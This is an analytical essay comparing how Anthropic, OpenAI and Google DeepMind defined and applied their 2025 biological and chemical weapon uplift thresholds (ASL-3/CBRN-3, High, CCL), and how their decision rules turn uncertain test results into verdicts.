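# Whether ASL-3, "High" and critical capability level verdicts mark the same AI capability

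## What ASL-3, High and critical capability level each refer to

Developers of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, publish policies on what they will do if a model becomes able to help someone cause mass harm. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons feature prominently in these policies. The concern is *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other tools. Each policy describes abilities that would call for stronger protections, and each such description is a *capability threshold*. The developer tests a new model, judges whether it has reached the threshold, and publishes this verdict, usually in a *system card*, the document that accompanies a model's release and reports its safety tests.

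In 2025 three developers published similar-sounding verdicts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May under protections it calls ASL-3. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for users, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. In August Google DeepMind warned that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached a critical capability level (CCL) for CBRN weapons. All three verdicts concerned help for people who could not build such a weapon unaided, so they may seem to show that the companies reached the same level of capability within a few months.

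ASL-3, however, is a package of safeguards, while High and CCLs are capability thresholds. Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below a CCL to give warning before a model reaches it.

### Three policies and their vocabulary

The policies resemble one another partly because they draw on earlier frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) credits METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with the framework that Anthropic built on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI's two main internal reports parallel Anthropic's. In version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind cites both policies among the documents that informed its own. Borrowing a structure in this way leads to similar wording, whether or not the companies have agreed on what the words measure.

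Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy is dated 31 March 2025, and version 2.2 is dated 14 May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.2 stayed in force until a complete rewrite in February 2026. Both versions define an AI Safety Level (ASL) Standard as a set of technical and operational measures for training and deploying a model safely. Until October 2024, Anthropic also used "ASL" for the models themselves. It dropped that sense so that it could attach safeguards to specific capabilities instead of broad classes of model, but its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 still refers to "ASL-3 thresholds" and "ASL-3 risks".

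Models reach capability thresholds, and ASL-3 is the standard of safeguards that Anthropic applies in response. Anthropic must apply the ASL-3 Standard when a model reaches CBRN-3, its threshold for significant help to people with basic technical training. It also requires the security half of the Standard for a model that reaches AI R&D-4, which would mean the model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company also applies the Standard when it cannot show that a model is far enough below a threshold. ASL-3 security therefore does not establish what a model can do, or even that Anthropic has found it above any threshold. When Anthropic revised its list of thresholds in March 2025, it said that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

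OpenAI's High is itself a capability threshold. The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets separate High and Critical thresholds for three "Tracked Categories", which are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical capability brings a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI deleted its earlier "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in how it ran the framework, so High, despite its name, is the lowest level that has any consequences. The level applies to one category at a time, so OpenAI can treat a model as High in biology but lower in cybersecurity.

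Google DeepMind defines a critical capability level (CCL) as a level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. Its "critical" does not correspond to OpenAI's "Critical". The CCL in Google's CBRN domain, *CBRN uplift 1*, concerns significant help to an actor with few resources, and is closest to OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology covers models that can help experts develop novel threats or complete the work without a human.

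Google DeepMind adds an alert threshold to the "early warning evaluations" it runs at intervals. A model that reaches this threshold may reach the CCL before the next round of tests, so the alert can come while the model is still short of the CCL. The company then assesses how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. OpenAI also sets certain scores in advance, which it calls "indicative thresholds", but these signal that a model may already have crossed the capability threshold.

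Google released version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 22 September. It kept the CCLs and alerts but reworded the CBRN threshold, so a Google verdict from August and one from November are based on different versions of the framework. In February, Google had also cautioned that it chose its CCLs conservatively and that it was unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm. The corresponding passage in the September version omits that caution.

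### What each verdict triggers

Anthropic must apply both halves of the ASL-3 Standard to a model that reaches CBRN-3. The deployment half requires it to show that its system withstands persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main new defence for Opus 4, a set of classifiers. These are separate language models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers, and block a narrow band of dangerous material. Anthropic aimed them at "universal jailbreaks", prompting strategies that reliably defeat a model's protections. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

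The security half concerns theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without its safeguards. Anthropic commits to being highly protected against criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state programmes that attack indiscriminately. The commitment excludes states that target the company specifically. It had also excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and version 2.2, which took effect in the month Opus 4 was released, extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

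If OpenAI gives a model a High verdict in biology, it must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model, and security controls that meet its own High standard while developing it. That standard lists practices such as layered defences, tightly limited access and outside audits, and OpenAI aligns it with general schemes like ISO 27001 and SOC 2. It does not specify which classes of attacker the controls should defeat or adopt a level from any outside scale. After a Critical verdict, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

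For a model at a CCL, Google DeepMind requires a *safety case*, an assessable argument that the company has reduced the risk to an appropriate level. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before general release. For the theft of weights, Google DeepMind uses a scale from the research organisation RAND, and it recommends security in line with RAND's level 2 for CBRN uplift 1. It reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to have the means to steal it. In version 3.0, Google kept level 2 but also allowed itself to judge another level adequate, such as one that matches the protection other developers give to similar models.

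On paper, Anthropic plans for a wider range of thieves than Google DeepMind does. That difference reflects the companies' opinions about who would try to steal a model and how much is worth spending to stop them, not which company's model is more capable. All three companies also make their decisions internally. Anthropic's chief executive decides together with its Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's leadership decides on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee can have the decision reversed. No outside body certifies that a model has reached CBRN-3, High or CBRN uplift 1, or reconciles one company's verdict with another's.

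### The verdicts of 2025

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model had passed the CBRN-3 threshold. After launching the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had by then found them necessary. Anthropic says it wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to have to refine them. Tests of Opus 4 then lent the decision some support. The model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some stand-in tasks for weapons work, and some of the outside specialists who probed it reported that it behaved unlike any model they had tested before. Anthropic ruled out only the need for the next Standard up, ASL-4, and kept open the option of removing the ASL-3 protections if further testing put the model below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, released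 alongside Opus 4, stayed under ASL-2.

OpenAI was in a similar position two months later. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, the capability it defines as High, and that it was taking a precautionary approach. It used almost the same wording for GPT-5 in August.

OpenAI can treat a model as High without finding that it is High, a distinction Fortune (2025) missed in its report on ChatGPT agent. The report said the classification meant the model could give novices meaningful assistance with known biological or chemical threats. That is a fair description of the threshold, but OpenAI had adopted the label without claiming that the model had this ability.

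Later in the year, Anthropic's doubts shifted to a higher threshold in biology and to a different domain. The *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum*, published on 5 August, lists biology tests meant to rule out ASL-4 before some additional ASL-3 tests. In the autumn, the company reported trouble ruling out AI R&D-4, a threshold unrelated to weapons, for Claude Opus 4.5. The year's main verdicts are below, with the developers' own words in quotation marks.

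| 2025 | Model | Threshold at issue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN-3 | Anthropic: "precautionary, provisional action" |
| May | Claude Sonnet 4 | CBRN-3 | Anthropic: "remained below the ASL-3 thresholds of concern" |
| July | ChatGPT agent | High, biological and chemical | OpenAI: "treat this launch as High capability" |
| August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN uplift 1 | Google DeepMind: CCL possibly reached |
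| August | GPT-5 | High, biological and chemical | OpenAI: "treat gpt-5-thinking as High capability" |
| Autumn | Claude Opus 4.5 | AI R&D-4 | Anthropic, looking back in February 2026: ruling it out "is becoming increasingly difficult" |

The verdicts also apply to different things. Anthropic judged a model. In July, OpenAI judged a "launch", meaning a model together with its browser, terminal and connections to other services, and in August it singled out one member of the GPT-5 family.

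### Three senses of equivalence

Someone who calls the verdicts equivalent may mean that the thresholds describe the same ability, which a reader can check by comparing the wording of the policies. They may instead mean that the models measured the same, which nobody can establish without results from the same tests on all the companies' models. Or they may mean that every company would have reached the same verdict from the same evidence, which depends on how each company decides when the evidence is unclear.

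A model can easily meet one of these senses and not another. Suppose two laboratories test the same model, and the results neither confirm a danger nor rule it out. A laboratory that has promised stronger safeguards unless it can show that the danger is absent would have to add them, but one that acts only once it can show that the danger is present would not act.

Even within a single company, a change of label, taken alone, is poor evidence of a jump in ability. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, ChatGPT agent scored much like earlier OpenAI models such as o3 on the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. Yet it was the first product that OpenAI treated as High in biology. Part of the explanation may be that such tests miss some abilities, since an agent with a browser and a terminal can do things that a set of questions does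 not reveal.

### From three alarms to equal capability

The inference from "all three companies sounded the alarm" to "all three models were equally capable" rests on at least five premises:

1. The thresholds concern the same actor, with similar training, money and time.
2. The companies measure the model's help against the same baseline, that is, the tools the actor would have without it.
3. They have the same harm in view, both in the kind of weapon and in the scale of the damage.
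4. They follow the same decision rule, so that a given amount of doubt leads to the same verdict at each company.
5. Their evidence is comparable: tests of similar difficulty, run on versions of the models that are equally free of built-in refusals.

If the premises about actor, baseline and harm all hold, the companies are at least considering the same threshold. There is reason to doubt the premise about the baseline, since Anthropic compares its model with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021 and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Even if the thresholds match, the decision rule and the evidence must justify inferring from a verdict that a model has the capability. That inference is hard to support when Anthropic and OpenAI both announced protections while declining to affirm that their models had the ability the protections are for.

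Even if every premise were true, a further difficulty would remain, because a threshold marks only a minimum. Two models that have both passed it may still differ widely in capability. If developers merely cannot rule out that two models have passed it, one may turn out to be above the threshold and the other below.

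## How the biological and chemical thresholds were worded

Each company defined its threshold in a sentence or two. The definitions differ on whom the model helps, how much it must help, what the person could do without it, which weapons count and how much harm must follow.

Anthropic's policy summarizes CBRN-3 in the main text and defines it more fully in an appendix. The table below uses the appendix definition and includes both of Google DeepMind's 2025 wordings. The February wording comes from the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which adds a footnote on the baseline, and the later one comes from Google's September framework.

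| | Anthropic, CBRN-3 | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, February | Google DeepMind, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "basic STEM backgrounds", with funding and up to a year | "novice", meaning anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" | "low-resourced actor" | "low to medium resourced actors" |
| Degree of help | "significantly assist" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables" the novice | "significantly assist" with "dual-use scientific protocols" | "uplift in reference scenarios" |
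| Baseline | "2023-level online resources" | "tools available in 2021" | no generative AI | no generative AI |
| Weapons | all CBRN | "known biological or chemical threats" | all CBRN | all CBRN |
| Harm | no minimum | no minimum in the definition itself | "mass casualty event" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

### The person and the help

Anthropic and OpenAI both specify the technical background of the person the model would help. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), so a software engineer would qualify. OpenAI requires a "relevant" background, which presumably means some biology or chemistry. OpenAI's novice may therefore start with more useful knowledge than Anthropic's and need less help from the model.

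Google DeepMind describes the person by their resources, so a trained microbiologist with no money counts as a low-resourced actor and a rich amateur does not. In September Google widened the group to include medium-resourced actors, but it did not specify how much money, equipment or staff either term allows.

Only Anthropic sets a time limit. It assumes that the attacker has funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Suppose a novice could finish a project in three years with older tools and in ten months with the model. Under Anthropic's test, the novice would fail without the model and succeed with it. Under OpenAI's, the novice would eventually succeed either way, and it is unclear whether saving two years counts as enabling them.

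These assumptions affect how one reads the evidence. Seven outside experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience. Someone with undergraduate biology would still need practical skills and judgement. The model also made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. An attacker with funding and a year to work might recover from one such error, but an attacker with neither might give up.

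OpenAI's wording is the strictest about how much help a model must give. The assistance must be meaningful and enable a novice to create the threat, so a novice who gets much further than before but still fails would not count. Anthropic requires significant help, which could include raising a small chance of success to a larger one.

Google DeepMind's February definition also concerns an increase in ability, but it specifies help with dual-use protocols, which are laboratory procedures with both legitimate and harmful uses. Read literally, it would exclude help with buying equipment or planning an attack. The September version replaces the protocols with reference scenarios, which Google does not describe in the framework.

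Anthropic worded CBRN-3 in two slightly different ways. In the summary, the model must help people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while in the appendix it must help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that could help only with releasing a weapon someone already had would meet the appendix version but not the summary version. Anthropic used both versions in its report on the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's definition covers only creating a threat, although the risk listed beside it is more frequent terrorist attacks.

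The companies also rely on details they do not publish. Anthropic acknowledges that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a list of CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections, and treats that list as sensitive. Google DeepMind withholds the details of its threat models, which describe how an attack might unfold, to prevent misuse. Similarities and differences in the published wording may therefore not reflect those in the companies' private criteria.

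### The weapons and the harm

CBRN-3 and both of Google DeepMind's definitions cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's High covers only known biological and chemical threats. OpenAI places nuclear and radiological weapons in a "Research Category", which it studies but has not yet given High and Critical thresholds. In its tracked biological and chemical category, OpenAI also uses biological tests as the indicator for chemical capability, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

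OpenAI's definition of severe harm, with its figure of thousands killed or gravely injured, is more precise than anything in the other two thresholds. OpenAI uses this figure mainly to decide which categories to track. It tracks a capability only if the capability could plausibly lead to harm on that scale, the capability can be measured, the harm is not already possible with existing tools, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

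The definition of High does not repeat the figure of thousands killed or injured, so it could be read as covering either any known biological or chemical threat or only those that could cause harm on that scale. The narrower reading fits the framework's purpose better, but the broader one is closer to the wording.

Anthropic's overall policy concerns catastrophic harm, but its CBRN-3 threshold applies to CBRN weapons of any size. Google DeepMind includes the harm in its definition but doesn't quantify it. Its September wording, "severe scale", could include economic damage, unlike "mass casualty event".

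In its system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI describes the High threshold differently than in the framework, as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". This wording is stricter about the outcome, since the harm must be severe and biological. A model that enabled a novice to make a small quantity of a known toxin might be High under the framework but not under the card.

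The card is less strict, however, about how much the model must help. The help must be meaningful, but the novice does not have to succeed, and the harm does not have to come from a known threat. A model that took a novice most of the way to making a deadly pathogen might meet the card's threshold but not the framework's, so neither version is stricter overall.

When OpenAI wrote in July that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent had reached the threshold, it was using the card's version. A company could lack definitive evidence about severe harm and still have good evidence that a novice could use the model to create a lesser threat.

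### What the baseline does to the measured uplift

Because uplift is measured from the baseline, a weaker baseline makes the same model look more dangerous.

OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT. Anthropic's baseline is the online resources of 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both available, but it is unclear whether chatbots count as online resources. Anthropic says it wants to measure risk relative to the world of 2023 to understand how much risk current models create, which suggests that the baseline excludes at least the newer chatbots. The company also acknowledges that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

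Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, with no date specified. This baseline improves as search engines, databases and the published literature do, but it never includes chatbots.

Suppose that 30% of novices with access to a new model complete a harmless task that stands in for weapons work. This figure and the other success rates below are invented.

| What the novices have instead of the new model | Share who succeed | Uplift from the new model |
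|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 (OpenAI) | 5% | 25 points, or 6 times |
| Online resources of 2023, chatbots excluded (Anthropic, narrow reading) | 6% | 24 points, or 5 times |
| Online resources of 2023, chatbots included (Anthropic, broad reading) | 12% | 18 points, or 2.5 times |
| Today's internet without generative AI (Google DeepMind) | 10% | 20 points, or 3 times |
| Today's internet with other companies' chatbots | 25% | 5 points, or 1.2 times |

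The model is the same in every row. If all three companies regarded a threefold improvement as significant, it would pass OpenAI's test easily and Google DeepMind's narrowly, and would pass or fail Anthropic's depending on whether chatbots count. The comparison also depends on the measure used, because in the first four rows the uplift varies less in percentage points (18 to 25) than as a ratio (2.5 to 6).

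None of the three companies uses the baseline in the last row. Amazon comes close, because its threshold requires material uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools. With such a baseline, each new model could look harmless beside the one before, even as the ability of novices keeps rising. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, calls this a "shifting goalpost" and recommends a baseline set at a fixed year as one way to avoid it. The brief also warns that a fixed year may prove too inflexible in the long run, and it leaves the choice of baseline open.

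With a baseline fixed at 2021, a model no better than its rivals would still show the full 25 points of uplift over that year's tools, although releasing it might add little to the danger. Google considers rival models at a later stage, when it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. Crossing a threshold with an old baseline can therefore show that AI has made novices more capable without showing that this particular model did.

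### Four invented models

Imaginary models with narrow abilities make it easier to see where the definitions part. Each one below can do only what its row describes.

| What the model can do | CBRN-3 | High | CBRN uplift 1, either wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a poor but expert actor make a known pathogen | No | No | Probably |
| Help a novice make an agent that could kill dozens | Yes | Yes, if the agent is a known one | Unclear |
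| Help a novice build a radiological device, and nothing else | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Help a novice more than the tools of 2021 could, but less than today's web search | Unclear | Yes, if the help enables the novice | No |

An expert with little money falls outside CBRN-3, because Anthropic assumes someone with funding and no specialised expertise. Anthropic's next threshold, CBRN-4, concerns state programmes with moderate resources and expert teams, so this person falls between the two. OpenAI's thresholds leave a similar gap, because High concerns novices and the part of Critical that concerns experts requires a novel threat. Google DeepMind's definitions do cover this person if "resourced" refers to money and equipment, not know-how.

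This gap matters if a model helps experts more than beginners. The specialists who tried ChatGPT agent expected people with laboratory experience to benefit most from it.

For the agent that could kill dozens of people, whether the model meets a threshold depends on the minimum harm the threshold requires. CBRN-3 has no minimum, so the model meets it unless the agent is missing from Anthropic's private list. The model also meets the literal definition of High if the agent is known. But dozens of deaths fall short of OpenAI's figure for severe harm, so the model probably doesn't meet the system card's version of the threshold. Dozens of deaths might or might not count as a "mass casualty event" or as harm at "severe scale".

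The thresholds differ most clearly for a model that could help someone build a radiological device. Anthropic would have to apply the ASL-3 Standard to it. OpenAI could not rate this ability High in any category, though it lists heightened safeguards, in consultation with the US government, as a possible response. Google DeepMind's definition covers the domain, but the device must also meet the definition's other conditions. A device that mainly contaminated buildings and killed few people would not meet the February wording. Under the September wording, the outcome would depend on whether Google has a reference scenario for the device.

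A model that does worse than today's web search can still meet OpenAI's definition, because the companies use different baselines. It fails Google DeepMind's definition if "web search" means ordinary search without AI-written answers. Whether it meets Anthropic's depends on how it compares with what was online in 2023, which this description doesn't specify.

Models have broad abilities, and one that is good enough at everything will meet all the definitions. Differences in wording matter most for models near the thresholds, as those of 2025 may have been.

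### How far the definitions converge

In May 2025, before that year's verdicts, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief comparing the frameworks of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found "slight variations on the same core capability", namely the ability to significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum described this as an emerging consensus on "non-expert uplift".

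The biological and chemical thresholds have a good deal in common. All six companies defined them by what a model could help someone do, rather than by the computing power used in training or the estimated probability of a disaster. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all focus on people who lack something that professional weapons programmes have, and all measure the model's contribution against a world without the model. The differences in wording would hardly matter for a model that could guide an ordinary science graduate through every stage of making and releasing a deadly pathogen.

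The consensus is narrower than the thresholds. It concerns only biology, so it excludes the disagreement over radiological and nuclear weapons, and it does not distinguish between kinds of non-expert. Microsoft's framework has separate levels for two of them. Its "High" level is meaningful uplift that helps a person of medium skill, such as someone with a STEM education, to develop and deliver a known CBRN threat. Its "Critical" level is a significant lowering of the barriers for a low-skilled person. Anthropic's science graduate resembles Microsoft's person of medium skill, so "non-expert uplift" can refer to more than one level of ability.

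The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "significant" and its substitutes, "meaningful" and "material", leave developers to judge for themselves how much uplift is enough, which may make comparisons between organisations less reliable. It recommends using the shared threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards, a more modest use than ranking models by capability.

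Another objection to OpenAI's High threshold is that it requires the model to enable "novice" actors without specifying how many. The threshold might be met when one novice in ten thousand succeeds because of the model, or only when nearly all do, which would be a very different level of capability. If the true rate were one in ten thousand, a trial would need about 30,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A trial of ordinary size could therefore find no effect even if the model met the threshold on the lower reading.

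The same objection applies to Anthropic. CBRN-3 concerns help to "individuals or groups", and a model could greatly help a few gifted people while doing little for the rest. The assumptions about funding, time and expertise narrow which people count but do not specify what share of them must benefit. Google DeepMind's February definition has the same gap, since "a low-resourced actor" could mean a typical one or the most talented one.

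The September wording partly addresses the objection, because expected harm takes the success rate into account. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack and none would succeed without the model. If the model enables one of them to succeed, the additional expected harm is the harm of one attack. If it enables 500, it is 500 times as great. Google does not have to choose in advance what share of people the model must enable, but it does have to decide how much additional harm counts as severe, and it gives no figure.

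Expected harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack. If that number rose, a model could cross Google's threshold without any change in its abilities, but its status under the definitions of CBRN-3 and High would stay the same.

### CB-1 and CB-2

In 2026 Anthropic replaced its CBRN thresholds with two that cover only chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party page that reproduces the new definitions, describes the CB-1 threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" such weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

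Anthropic's CB-1 describes almost the same actor and degree of help as the summary version of CBRN-3. It drops radiological and nuclear weapons, which brings it closer to OpenAI's High. Its reference to catastrophic damage also brings it closer to OpenAI's idea of severe harm and to Google DeepMind's definitions, although CB-1 gives no number of deaths. Of the four invented models, the one limited to a radiological device would no longer reach Anthropic's threshold, and the one whose agent could kill dozens probably would not either.

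Other differences remain. CB-1 is not explicitly restricted to known weapons, although *CB Threat Models* interprets it that way. The definition does not include a baseline year, whereas OpenAI uses 2021 as its baseline and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. It also does not specify what share of people the model must help.

The page also reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released in 2026, had probably crossed CB-1, partly because its information saves even experts substantial time. But CB-1 is about people with basic training, who may not be able to use information that helps an expert.

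CB-2 covers novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic revised this threshold in version 3.3 of its policy, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company documents. The threshold previously described a model that assists expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Now the model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but going by ConductAtlas' summary, it also appears to raise the threshold, since a model could speed up a capable team considerably without being able to replace a world-leading specialist.

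The revised CB-2 is closer to OpenAI's Critical threshold, but it still does not cover an expert with little money who wants to make a known pathogen. That case falls between Anthropic's lower and upper thresholds.

Google DeepMind has kept the broader scope. Its framework still had a single CBRN domain when the company updated it in April 2026, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. By narrowing its thresholds to chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has moved closer to OpenAI's scope and further from Google DeepMind's.

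## How each developer turned uncertain evidence into a verdict

A capability threshold describes an ability, and a company still has to decide whether a given model has it. Tests of the 2025 models did not settle this, so the verdicts depended partly on how each company handles uncertainty. The companies differ mainly in whether they require proof that a model is dangerous or proof that it is not.

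### What the policies required and what they allowed

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic keeps a model on the ordinary ASL-2 protections only if it can show that the model is "sufficiently below" the threshold. If it cannot, it must "act as though" the model has passed the threshold, apply the ASL-3 Standard, and check that the model does not also need ASL-4. Anthropic writes in a footnote that there may be a long period when models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction, which is what happened in 2025.

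To show that a model is far enough below, Anthropic has to do four things:

- identify the most likely and most damaging ways to misuse the model;
- run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills;
- demonstrate that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get useful results from a version without safety training;
- forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

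Anthropic also leaves a safety margin in case someone fine-tunes or steals the model and improves it in the following months, an effect it calls very difficult to estimate. These demands concern the quality of the evidence as much as the model, so a model could do badly on every test and still be placed under ASL-3 because the company had not tried hard enough to draw out its abilities.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is good enough. Before deploying the model, they must share their decision and the report behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The policy does not mention approval by either body at this step.

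When Anthropic announced the protections for Claude Opus 4, it said its policy allows it to err on the side of caution and use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. In the same announcement, it also said the policy requires the upgrade for any model that it has not yet determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold, and it had not determined this for Opus 4. On that reading, the policy required the protections that Anthropic had described as a choice. Both descriptions can be true if the company chose the protections before it had finished testing, since the unfinished testing would have obliged it to apply them anyway.

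The condition for removing the protections is also ambiguous. Anthropic's announcement said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that Opus 4 had not surpassed the threshold, but its policy requires the model to be *sufficiently* below the threshold. A model just under the threshold would meet the first condition but might not meet the second.

OpenAI's framework leaves more to judgement. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, receives a report on the automated tests. Its three main options are to find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. OpenAI bases the finding on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a high score alone is not enough to decide it. The framework's section on these findings has no rule for evidence that is still inconclusive after the deeper research.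 According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group also reviews safeguards and can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

The framework therefore allowed OpenAI to treat ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, but did not clearly require it to. OpenAI reasoned that ChatGPT agent was only a little better than earlier models, but those were already "on the cusp" of High, and several small improvements could together take a model across the threshold.

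When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google must investigate and draw up a response plan, but the plan's contents are flexible. Google may just add more tests if the model is still far from the CCL, or pause deployment or further development if the available safeguards look inadequate. The February 2025 framework requires a safety case for models that reach a CCL. Google DeepMind prepared one for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think even though nobody had determined that the model had reached a CCL. The company's Responsibility and Safety Council, the internal body that makes release decisions, reviewed the safety case before launch.

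In the model card for Deep Think, Google DeepMind says that it needs more study to determine whether the model has reached the CCL, and that it added safeguards because it could not rule this out. By November, the company was describing this precaution as a general rule in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It designates such a model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL", applies safeguards accordingly, and includes a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models. This is close to Anthropic's rule, although Google DeepMind also keeps the earlier alert.

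### Three rules applied to one estimate

Suppose a company measures uplift as a ratio, so that an uplift of 3 means that novices are three times as likely to succeed with the model as without it. The company has a best estimate *u*, a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *H*. The capability threshold is *T*, and the alert mark *A* is somewhere below it. Three simple rules are then possible:

- **Rule in:** declare that the model has reached the threshold if *L* > *T*.
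- **Rule out:** declare that the model is below the threshold if *H* < *T*, and otherwise add safeguards.
- **Alert:** raise an alert if *u* > *A*, then investigate whether the model has reached *T*.

The same measurement can lead to three different verdicts. In a hypothetical case, a model has an estimated uplift of 3, with a range of 2 to 6. The threshold is 5 and the alert mark is 2.5. A company that uses the rule-in test concludes that nobody has shown the model to be dangerous, because the lower bound, 2, is below 5. A company that uses the rule-out test cannot clear the model and must add safeguards, because the upper bound, 6, is above 5. A company with an alert mark raises an alert, because 3 is above 2.5, but does not decide whether the model has reached the threshold, because 5 is inside the range.

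Anthropic's policy follows the rule-out test, and Google DeepMind's August verdict combined that test with an alert. No company used a strict rule-in test for its biology verdicts in 2025. OpenAI's framework could allow one, but OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, which a company that required *L* > *T* would not have done. OpenAI's approach was closer to the rule-out test, though it was a judgement in a particular case rather than a standing obligation.

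All three companies also weigh several kinds of evidence instead of computing a single uplift figure, so the formulas simplify what they do. The formulas still show how a change in the model or the tests affects a verdict. The invented cases below keep the threshold at 5 and the alert mark at 2.5.

| Case | Estimate and range | Rule in | Rule out | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3 (2 to 6) | Not shown | Cannot rule out | Yes |
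| Same model, better tests | 3 (2.5 to 4) | Not shown | Below threshold | Yes |
| Stronger model, good tests | 4 (3.5 to 4.5) | Not shown | Below threshold | Yes |
| Weaker model, poor tests | 2 (0.5 to 7) | Not shown | Cannot rule out | No |
| Much stronger model | 8 (6 to 11) | Reached | Cannot rule out | Yes |

Better tests reverse the "cannot rule out" verdict on the original model, although the model has not changed. A "cannot rule out" verdict therefore depends on the developer's uncertainty as well as the model's ability. Better tests could instead have confirmed the danger, for instance by narrowing the range to between 5.2 and 5.8, and the verdict was compatible with either outcome.

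The rule can rank models in the wrong order. It requires the stronger safeguards for the model with an estimated uplift of 2, because that model was poorly tested, but not for the model with an estimated uplift of 4. Someone who inferred capability from safeguards would conclude that the weaker model was more dangerous.

The verdict also depends heavily on how sure the company wants to be. If the original range of 2 to 6 should contain the true value 95% of the time, an 80% range might run from about 2.3 to 4.7, which would clear the model. Anthropic requires that a model be "unlikely" to reach a threshold, but does not give a probability. Adding headroom for later improvements makes a model harder to clear. If the company adds 30% to the upper bound of 4 in the second row, the bound becomes 5.2 and the company can no longer rule the threshold out.

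The right alert mark depends on how often the company tests. A mark of 2.5 makes sense if the company expects uplift to no more than double, to 5, before its next test. If it tested twice as often, and growth was steady, it could raise the mark to about 3.5, and the original model would no longer trigger an alert. Google says it may adjust its alert thresholds or test more often if progress is too fast for its safety buffer. Two developers with the same CCL could set different alert marks just because they test at different intervals.

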